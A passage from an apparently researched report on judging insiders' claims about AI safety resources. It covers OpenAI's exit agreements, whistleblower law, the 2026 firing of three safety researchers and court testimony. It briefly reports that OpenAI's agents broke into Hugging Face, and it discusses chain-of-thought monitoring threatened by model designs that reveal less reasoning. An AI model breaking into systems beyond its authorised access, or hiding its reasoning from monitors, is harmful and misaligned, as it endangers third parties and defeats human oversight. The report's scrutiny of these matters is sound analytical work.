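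### Evidence from employer reviews

Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, but economists have studied a similar problem with websites where people rate their employers. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (2018), Ioana Marinescu, Nadav Klein, Andrew Chamberlain and Morgan Smart used data from Glassdoor, one of the largest of these sites. Some people review their employer there unprompted, while others do it because Glassdoor offers fuller access to visitors who contribute a review. The second group has a reason to write even if their opinions are lukewarm.

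The two groups' ratings were distributed differently, with more extreme opinions among the volunteers. The difference was large enough to change which industries ranked highest for employee satisfaction. Since the researchers couldn't learn from Glassdoor's data what all employees thought, they also ran a randomised experiment with online workers, letting some choose whether to review their employer and requiring others to do so. The voluntary and compulsory reviews again had different distributions. Fairly high payments and an appeal to help other people each reduced the bias.

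This supports the model's assumption that people who volunteer their views are unrepresentative, but not the simpler belief that they mostly have a grievance, because enthusiasts volunteer too. A current employee who posts unprompted that safety work gets everything it needs is as self-selected as a former employee who posts that it gets nothing.

The comparison has limits. An anonymous review takes a few minutes and risks little, whereas a public resignation can end a career, so people who resign publicly are probably even less typical than those who volunteer Glassdoor reviews. The study also measured opinions, not facts. Selection affects how many complaints readers hear and how angry those complaints are, but it doesn't change the figures in a dated compute budget. If Robinson had published the number of days his colleagues had for each of the 12 launches, OpenAI could have checked every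 figure against its own records, however unusual his decision to speak was.

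## OpenAI's exit agreements: non-disparagement terms and equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. They also had to keep the agreement itself secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether few former employees complained because they were content or because they were bound by a contract.

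### What leavers had to sign

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper disclosed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity.

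Equity often made up most of what OpenAI employees expected to earn. They received it as units that vested over time and regarded vested units as pay that nobody could take back. Because OpenAI was a private company, they usually had to wait for it to organise a sale, called a "tender offer", before they could cash out.

Five days after Piper's report, Vox published some of the paperwork, which former employees had leaked. In the separation letter, OpenAI told departing employees that to keep their vested units, they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days, which included a promise not to criticise the company. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and in return for the signature, OpenAI let people keep equity they had already earned.

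OpenAI's own rule gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven. When one person asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another person, who wanted two more weeks, was warned by email that not signing "could impact your equity" and told that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

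After one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would still own his units but might not be able to sell them for years. The incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and to choose who took part in each sale.

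Most leavers signed, though some didn't know what they were agreeing to. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that several of his friends had signed on their last day without reading the whole document. The warning about equity was at the top, and the promise not to criticise OpenAI came a couple of pages later. He imagined that many others had signed thinking OpenAI would never dare to enforce the clause. In a comment on the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee who had signed recalled assuming that a strict reading was too absurd to be what the clause meant. The contract may have made little difference to these people, and would have most affected those who read contracts closely and take them seriously, who are probably also careful witnesses.

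### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left in April 2024 without signing. He later said his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to the Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, a reprint from the New York Times. TIME put it at about $2 million. Replying to a LessWrong post by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. Together, his figures imply that the family had about $2 million and would have had about $300,000 without the equity.

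Kokotajlo apparently kept his equity, although many accounts, including Piper's first report, say he gave it up. OpenAI told former staff on 23 May that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo told Patel that his decision "ended up working out better than I expected", and 80,000 Hours, which also interviewed him, says he risked the equity. His case is therefore evidence that OpenAI threatened to take equity, not that it took any. His refusal to sign was no less sincere, since he expected to lose the money when he made the decision.

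Although he refused to sign, the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI still limited what he could say after he left.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. The next day Altman apologised on X for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

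The leaked documents make it harder to believe that the leaders didn't know. Kwon signed the separation letter that contained the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, including the clauses that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity. When Vox asked how those clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI didn't answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

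The documents prove that the terms existed, that executives with the power to change them signed them, and that OpenAI used them to pressure people. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses, since chief executives sign long documents prepared by lawyers, and even some of OpenAI's departing employees signed theirs unread. Only emails or testimony could show what he knew. His claim that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity may well be true, but a company rarely needs to carry out a threat when nearly everyone gives in to it.

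On 22 May Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI promised former employees, in a memo that CNBC saw, that it would not enforce any non-disparagement terms they had signed. It also said it would remove those terms from its standard paperwork.

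When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, it made an exception for mutual agreements, in which each side had promised not to criticise the other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Those with mutual agreements were probably senior people with the power to negotiate. If so, the exception covered few people, but some of them would have known a great deal about how OpenAI divided its resources.

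The leaked letters show that Kahn's anonymous sources for the story about the missing compute had good reason to fear losing their equity.

### The complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers also complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The Washington Post (2024) reported on 13 July that it had obtained a seven-page letter to the commission in which they referred to a formal complaint. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have penalized workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. This is a more serious charge than restricting public criticism, because SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

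It is well established that whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the Associated Press a copy of their letter, dated 1 July, according to the AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A press release from the law firm KKC, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), treats it as settled that OpenAI broke the law, but the complaint gives only the whistleblowers' side.

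Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had, since 2023, requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. A high number would have shown that staff thought they needed permission. Zero would have been hard to interpret, because employees might have had nothing to report or been afraid to ask.

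### Anthropic's severance agreements

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that the company had never tied them to vested equity, that it had been removing them since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

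Some of these agreements were secret as well. In the discussion under McCandlish's statement, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the ones he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed one in return for a cash payment. He had no equity at stake, and he wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. Anthropic released him when he asked.

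Anthropic's terms put much less pressure on employees than OpenAI's. Those who refused OpenAI's terms stood to lose pay they had already earned, while refusing Anthropic's meant giving up only the payment it offered. But both companies' secrecy clauses misled outsiders in the same way, because nobody who read a former employee's polite farewell in 2023 could have known whether the writer had agreed not to criticize the company.

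### What silence means under a gag

In Section 5's model of 100 safety staff, silence from leavers who are free to talk multiplies the odds of "starved" by about 0.08. Now suppose that an exit agreement cuts the share of dissatisfied leavers who speak from 25% to 5%. With 12 such leavers at the starved company and 2 at the other, the expected numbers of critics become:

starved: 12 × 0.05 = 0.6

not starved: 2 × 0.05 = 0.1

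The chance that no critics come forward is e^(−0.6), or 55%, at the company that starves its safety work and e^(−0.1), or 90%, at the one that doesn't. Silence now reduces the odds that a company is starving its safety work to only 0.61 times their previous value.

Before May 2024, outsiders also didn't know whether departing employees had signed anything. The last row of the table gives the result for a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance of a secret agreement.

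| Leavers' freedom to speak | Silence if starved | Silence if not starved | Likelihood ratio | A 25% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5% | 61% | 0.08 | 3% |
| Agreement known to exist | 55% | 90% | 0.61 | 17% |
| Even chance of a secret agreement | 30% | 76% | 0.40 | 12% |

A reader who assumed in 2023 that OpenAI's former staff could speak freely would have lowered their estimate from 25% to 3% on hearing nothing from them. An estimate of 17% would have been more accurate. The 5% is invented, and the contract's true effect could have been smaller because many people didn't notice the clause or didn't believe in it.

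The same contract makes criticism stronger evidence when someone does speak out. At least one critic would do so 45% of the time at the company that starves its safety work and 10% of the time at the other, a ratio of about 4.7. The ratio is 2.4 when people are free to talk. Praise from someone bound by the agreement deserves little weight, because it was the only kind of opinion the person could safely express.

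OpenAI has released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement terms, so they may now criticise the company, but the confidentiality terms they accepted on joining still apply. Such terms usually cover facts like the number of chips a team has. A former researcher can therefore write, with little legal risk, that safety came second, but may hesitate to publish the team's compute budget. This could be one reason why the resignation statements of 2026 contained so few figures. The absence of a figure doesn't show that the speaker had none to give.

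### Stock options and whistleblowing

Equity can discourage people from speaking even without a gag clause, because they lose money if bad news lowers the company's value. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal looked for this effect in companies accused of falsifying their accounts in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016). They studied stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price, so the options gain value when the share price rises.

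The researchers studied 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies, according to CFO. Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence* describes these as American class actions from 1996 to 2011. The researchers compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees with those given by similar companies, and with those the same companies gave in years without violations.

From the start of the violation until its discovery, the accused companies' option grants to ordinary employees averaged 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. That is a 54% difference, but Fortune (2017) puts the increase during alleged misreporting at 14%, presumably because its figure adjusts for other differences between companies. Among companies that misreported, those that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

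The results don't prove that managers were buying silence. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". A fast-growing company may pay its staff in options to save cash and also be under pressure to exaggerate its profits, without the two being connected. The sample also consists of companies that shareholders sued, so it leaves out any fraud that stayed secret.

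OpenAI gave people a stronger incentive to stay silent than the one in the study. When one employee exposes false accounts, every colleague's options lose value, so those who keep quiet may lose their money anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, threatened the individual who spoke, and everyone who stayed silent kept their units.

OpenAI has dropped the threat, but former employees who hold units still have the ordinary incentive to avoid criticizing the company, because they profit when its valuation rises. Coxon made this point about Anthropic, which he left before any of his equity had vested, telling Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The incentive may be weaker for claims about safety resources than for claims of fraud, because news of false accounts almost always hurts a share price, whereas investors might not mind hearing that a company spends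 little on safety.

### Sacrifice and accuracy

A large sacrifice is good evidence against lying but not against honest mistakes (see Section 1). Imagine 100 claims by insiders, of which 60 are true, 10 are lies and 30 are honest mistakes. Suppose that everyone who told the truth or made an honest mistake would give up their equity to speak, but only one of the ten liars would. Of the 91 claims that come with a sacrifice, 60 are true, or 66%. That is only six points higher than before, even though nearly all the lies are gone. Suppose instead that readers consider only claims by people who had seen the relevant budget, and that this removes 25 of the 30 mistakes but none of the lies. Then 60 of the remaining 75 claims are true, or 80%. With these numbers, readers learn more from asking what a speaker saw than from asking what the speaker gave up.

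However, people usually think harder before an expensive decision, and those who are unsure of their facts may decide to take the money. Kokotajlo discussed his decision with his wife and friends and took legal advice. But that deliberation was about the contract, the money and the value of free speech, so it would not have corrected a mistake about how OpenAI spent its compute.

His refusal also came before any particular allegation. He explained on LessWrong that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, and added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". The $1.7 million is therefore evidence of how much he valued that freedom. It does not directly support his later estimate of how many safety researchers had left, which depends on how well he counted.

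The dollar figure probably overstates how much he felt he was sacrificing. In 2024 he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He told Patel that these expectations had influenced him, because he had asked himself what he would rather have once AI had transformed the world. He also said his family already had enough money. Someone who expected an ordinary retirement would have found the same choice much harder. People who signed to protect their savings may know as much about OpenAI as he does, and readers have no reason to think their accounts are less accurate.

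### Whistleblower law in 2026

Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo's group without charge, told the New York Times that whistleblower protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity. No general law requires an AI company to give a safety team a certain number of chips, so most claims about resources were unprotected in 2024. Legislators in California, Washington and Brussels have since addressed AI companies specifically.

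| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, as introduced | Breaches of federal law involving AI, certain security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Apparently still a bill; Grassley introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 |
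| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended by the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 forbids developers from using contracts, including exit agreements, to stop covered employees from making these reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the definition of a covered employee probably excludes a finance manager who knows how the company divides its compute. An older California law would protect that manager for reporting a suspected crime or other violation to the authorities, but not for reporting that the safety budget was small.

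An insider who says safety work is under-resourced would therefore need to connect that claim to something the law covers. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company published an inflated figure for its safety staff, an employee who knew the real figure might have a breach to report. The employee would have much weaker grounds for a report if the company had published no figure.

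The EU rules come closer to covering resources. The bloc's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, commits signatories to give appropriate staff, money and compute to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. "Appropriate" is vague, but an employee could at least argue that an under-resourced team was evidence of a breach. The directive also prevents employers from using a contract to waive its protections, but it would probably do little for someone employed in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

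As introduced, the federal bill would let people report to regulators, to Congress or within the company, and no employment contract could waive that right. Kokotajlo told Patel that making it legal to warn the government would persuade some people to speak, regardless of how well they were protected from retaliation. He based this on his own strong fear of breaking the law by accident.

SB 53 and the EU directive both protect people whose reports turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds for them. This is sensible, since few employees can see enough of a company to be certain. But it also means a claim isn't more likely to be accurate just because the law protects the person who made it.

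Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill creates a general right to talk to journalists, and the EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. Probably none of the three would protect an engineer in California who told a reporter how many chips her safety team had.

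## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and how companies answer insiders

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said this was a pretext and that OpenAI had punished them for their safety work. The dispute is more about retaliation and information sharing than budgets, and the researchers make no claim about staff, money or compute in their joint letter. OpenAI's replies are still relevant because companies answer complaints about resources in much the same ways.

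### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

Balesni and Korbak studied how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. People can use this text to check what a model is planning, but only if developers keep building models that write it down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some AI company staff spent the summer discussing designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and in August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets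 before sending him a copy.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason, as OpenAI's technical contact for an outside investigation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and that OpenAI then let METR and Redwood investigate for six days. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

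On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

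| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property | The same |
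| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

The deleted messages might have been the best evidence for either side. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If he is right, many people with nothing to hide use them, so using them is weak evidence of a leak. The Hans India's headline, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, is too simple, since Wang says OpenAI gave her a reason unrelated to Signal.

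### The letter and OpenAI's statement

On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They urged OpenAI to embed outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models monitorable and set clear rules for staff who work with outside safety groups. They denied leaking the Astra story and pointed out that it had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

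OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces in full. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it generally kept individual employment matters private. It also agreed with the letter about monitorability. Only OpenAI mentioned resources in this exchange. It said it invested "significant resources" in monitorability research but gave no figure.

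OpenAI's other descriptions of the misconduct were just as hard to check. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It later described a "pattern of misconduct", The Hans India reported. These descriptions make the conduct sound worse but identify no act that the researchers could dispute.

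### Whether the reason was a pretext

An employer can fire someone for a real breach of its rules and still be using the breach as a pretext, if it would have overlooked the same breach by a less outspoken employee. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If other staff had disappearing chats with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the case for a pretext would be much stronger. OpenAI's investigators questioned others and presumably know whether this happened.

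OpenAI tolerated some dissent. According to the letter, 394 of its employees had signed a petition for pacing AI development, and OpenAI can't have dismissed more than a few of them. Korbak had recently written, in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. But the three dismissed researchers had done more than sign a petition. Balesni was campaigning against the kind of design OpenAI had reportedly just used in its flagship model, and Korbak had argued internally that METR needed more access. OpenAI therefore had a stronger motive to remove them than to remove an ordinary signatory. Balesni also suggested a less sinister explanation, telling followers that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

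Some of the researchers' defenders accidentally weakened their case. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers for sharing information with an outside group. This defence assumes the researchers shared confidential information, which they deny. It wouldn't help them much legally either. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations.

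On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In September Altman had pledged to give such evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can't read the company's Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three researchers called this a retreat from Altman's pledge. If someone who isn't on an approved list of employees contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but an engineer who isn't on it still couldn't tell Apollo in confidence that a safety team was short of chips.

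By early December OpenAI had apparently not explained what the further breach was, and no court or independent investigator had ruled on the dismissals. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

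Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He had shared it about six months before his dismissal, and had also sent OpenAI's board a memo raising security concerns. By his account, the company told him it fired him over the memo instead of giving him a warning. In *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, a post about the case, Mowshowitz concludes that if this is true, it sounds like retaliation against a whistleblower.

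In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of passing information to outsiders after they had raised concerns inside the company. Neither case is about the size of a safety budget. The cases differ mainly in how much OpenAI reportedly told the people it dismissed. Aschenbrenner says he got a specific explanation, which made OpenAI look worse, while Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing. Mowshowitz suggests the earlier case may have influenced the later one. If so, OpenAI learned to explain less, which would be a sensible precaution whether or not it had good reasons for the dismissals.

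Mowshowitz also wrote in the 2024 post that he had "not seen any denials" of Aschenbrenner's claims. OpenAI denied the central one soon afterwards, when a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. She offered no proof, so readers had little reason to change their minds about the dismissal, but anyone who had treated the lack of a denial as confirmation had done so too early.

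### How companies answer

Most company replies to insiders fall into a few types, and several of these don't contradict the allegation at all.

| Answer | Example | What happens to the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Google, on a June 2024 letter from current and former AI company staff | It stands |
| Thanks or pride, with no denial | OpenAI's response to the same letter, that it was proud of its safety record | It stands |
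| A redefined promise | OpenAI's claim that its 20% compute pledge covered safety work across the company | The original claim stands unless the new definition is right |
| A large total | Facebook's figure for its overall spending on safety and security | It stands if it was about one team or a share |
| An attack on the speaker's conduct | OpenAI's "breach of trust" statement | OpenAI contradicts the claim of retaliation, but the safety concerns stand |
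| An appeal to privacy | The same statement, on employment matters | It stands |

The two replies from June 2024 come from the report that the Star-Advertiser reprinted. Companies often combine several types of reply. In its October statement, OpenAI praised the researchers, accused them of misconduct, cited privacy, and directly denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. That denial contradicts the researchers, but OpenAI gave no evidence for it, so it should change a reader's view only slightly.

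A company may also agree with its critic. According to KJZZ, a research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz was pleased but noted that OpenAI would have claimed to support them even if it didn't, which makes its agreement poor evidence of what it will do.

A redefined promise is the easiest of these answers to mistake for a rebuttal, because it often comes with a true statement. In November OpenAI said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This may well be accurate, but employees normally have Slack too, so sharing some resources doesn't necessarily give assessors the same access as employees. Musk's remark that safety was everyone's job at xAI could be mistaken for a rebuttal in a similar way.

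Proof that an insider was dishonest greatly weakens a claim that rests only on their word, but it doesn't weaken a claim about a compute budget that a reporter has already seen. A company can reasonably cite privacy to keep a personnel file closed, but a team's share of the chips isn't private information about anyone.

Companies sometimes reply that their rivals have the same problem. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's internal culture put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Pusateri thereby concedes that the challenge exists, though he may have a fair complaint about the attorney general's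 choice of target.

### The argument from cheap refutation

The reasoning that treats a missing figure as a sign that the insider is right goes roughly like this:

1. The company knows the true figure.
2. If the allegation is false, the figure would prove it.
3. Publishing the figure would cost the company less than the allegation does.
4. Therefore, if the allegation were false, the company would probably publish the figure.
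5. The company has not published it.
6. Therefore, the allegation is more likely to be true than it seemed before.

The strength of the conclusion depends on step 4. If the company would publish the figure with probability *r* if the allegation were false, and never if it were true, the likelihood ratio for silence is 1/(1 − *r*).

| Chance of publishing if the allegation is false | Likelihood ratio for silence | A 25% belief becomes |
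|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 63% |
| 50% | 2 | 40% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 27% |
| 0% | 1 | 25% |

We can estimate *r* from cases where a company had a good figure available. When OpenAI called Glass.ai's estimate of its safety staff too low, it could apparently have given the figure of about 200 that Kolter gave in court two months later, but it chose not to. One case can't establish a rate, but this one is a reason to doubt that *r* is anywhere near 80%.

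Trade secrecy is one possible reason for such silence, but it is a stronger reason for some subjects than for others. A count of chips could help a competitor, but a percentage reveals much less, and Anthropic has published one. How many days testers had with a model already on sale is hardly a secret. Secrecy is a serious reason in the dispute over the dismissals, though. Some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites, and OpenAI could hardly describe such a leak in detail without spreading it further. Even Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-like access excludes model architectures, according to Hindustan Times.

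Legal advice can also keep a company quiet even when it has a good answer. If OpenAI published detailed accusations, the researchers might sue for defamation, and lawyers in any later case could compare the statement with OpenAI's internal files. The company was also under investigation in California by then. These risks make it less surprising that OpenAI didn't tell the public more, but the lack of a private explanation is harder to excuse. Privacy doesn't justify keeping the grounds for a dismissal from the person dismissed, though a cautious lawyer might still advise against putting them in writing.

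If a company never comments on a subject, outsiders can infer nothing from its silence, because it would be silent either way. But OpenAI was not consistent, because it cited the privacy of employment matters in the same statement in which it announced a further breach of trust. After making that accusation public, it could claim only to be keeping the details private. The researchers could test that claim by publicly giving OpenAI permission to release its findings about them. This would remove privacy as an excuse, and they would be unlikely to do it if they expected the findings to be damaging.

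Step 2 of the argument has another problem. Suppose insiders say that a safety team got 2% of the compute it was promised, and the true figure is 30%. The allegation is false, but the company would still be reluctant to publish the real figure. Its silence is therefore better evidence that the real figure is embarrassing than that the insiders' figure is correct.

The argument is stronger when a company can answer in confidence. California alleges in its complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), that OpenAI responded to the attorney general's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, trade secrecy is a weaker excuse, since a company can usually ask investigators to keep sensitive files confidential. But this is the opposing side's account, and OpenAI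 says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

### What a complete rebuttal would contain

A complete rebuttal answers the allegation that the insider made, in the same units and for the same period. OpenAI could have dealt with the complaint about Superalignment's compute by publishing something like this invented statement:

"From July 2023 to May 2024, the Superalignment team used 1.1 million chip-hours. The chips we counted in our announcement could have supplied 10 million in that time, so the team received 11%. The 1.1 million includes only jobs that the team's members ran. We refused nine of the team's 14 requests for extra compute. An outside auditor has checked these figures against our usage logs, and its report is attached."

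The statement gives the denominator, the dates and the rule for what counts, so a former member of the team could point out any mistake. It also includes the refusals, which the company would rather leave out. These numbers would have disproved the claim that the team had 1–2% of the July 2023 compute, but confirmed that it got well under 20% in that period. If insiders meant 1–2% of a later, larger total, OpenAI would need to give that total too.

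A complete answer about the dismissals would identify the rule each researcher broke, when OpenAI introduced it, what the researcher did and how OpenAI treated others who had done the same. OpenAI could not safely publish all of this, but it could give the evidence to a lawyer both sides accepted. The lawyer would also need to hear from the researchers and read the files on the other employees OpenAI questioned. A short written finding on whether the evidence supported each dismissal would give outsiders far more information than "a breach of trust", without revealing anything about Astra's design.

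## Former OpenAI insiders under oath in Musk v. Altman

In the spring of 2026, former OpenAI insiders testified in a federal court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned a charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. He wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Musk's lawyers cited OpenAI's handling of safety as evidence that it no longer pursued its mission.

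### What an oath changes

A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under US federal law. Prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges over testimony in civil trials, so the threat is weaker than it sounds, and it doesn't apply to honest mistakes.

Cross-examination can catch some of those. The opposing lawyer can ask how the witness knows something and bring up facts the witness left out. Each side can also demand relevant documents before the trial, so a witness risks having an old email contradict her in front of the jury. And a judge can order her to answer questions that a confidentiality agreement would have stopped her from answering for a reporter.

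Federal courts require ordinary witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they describe, and mostly exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But a former director may, to explain her vote, repeat what someone told her. Her testimony then tells jurors what she heard but doesn't prove that it was true.

Insiders probably make honest mistakes more often than they lie, so cross-examination should help more than the oath, but only on subjects that lawyers raise.

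Fortune (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said.

### Campbell on the closure of two teams

Rosie Campbell, a former member of Brundage's AGI Readiness team, testified for Musk on 7 May. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there, and that it had closed both her team and Superalignment. Staff could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

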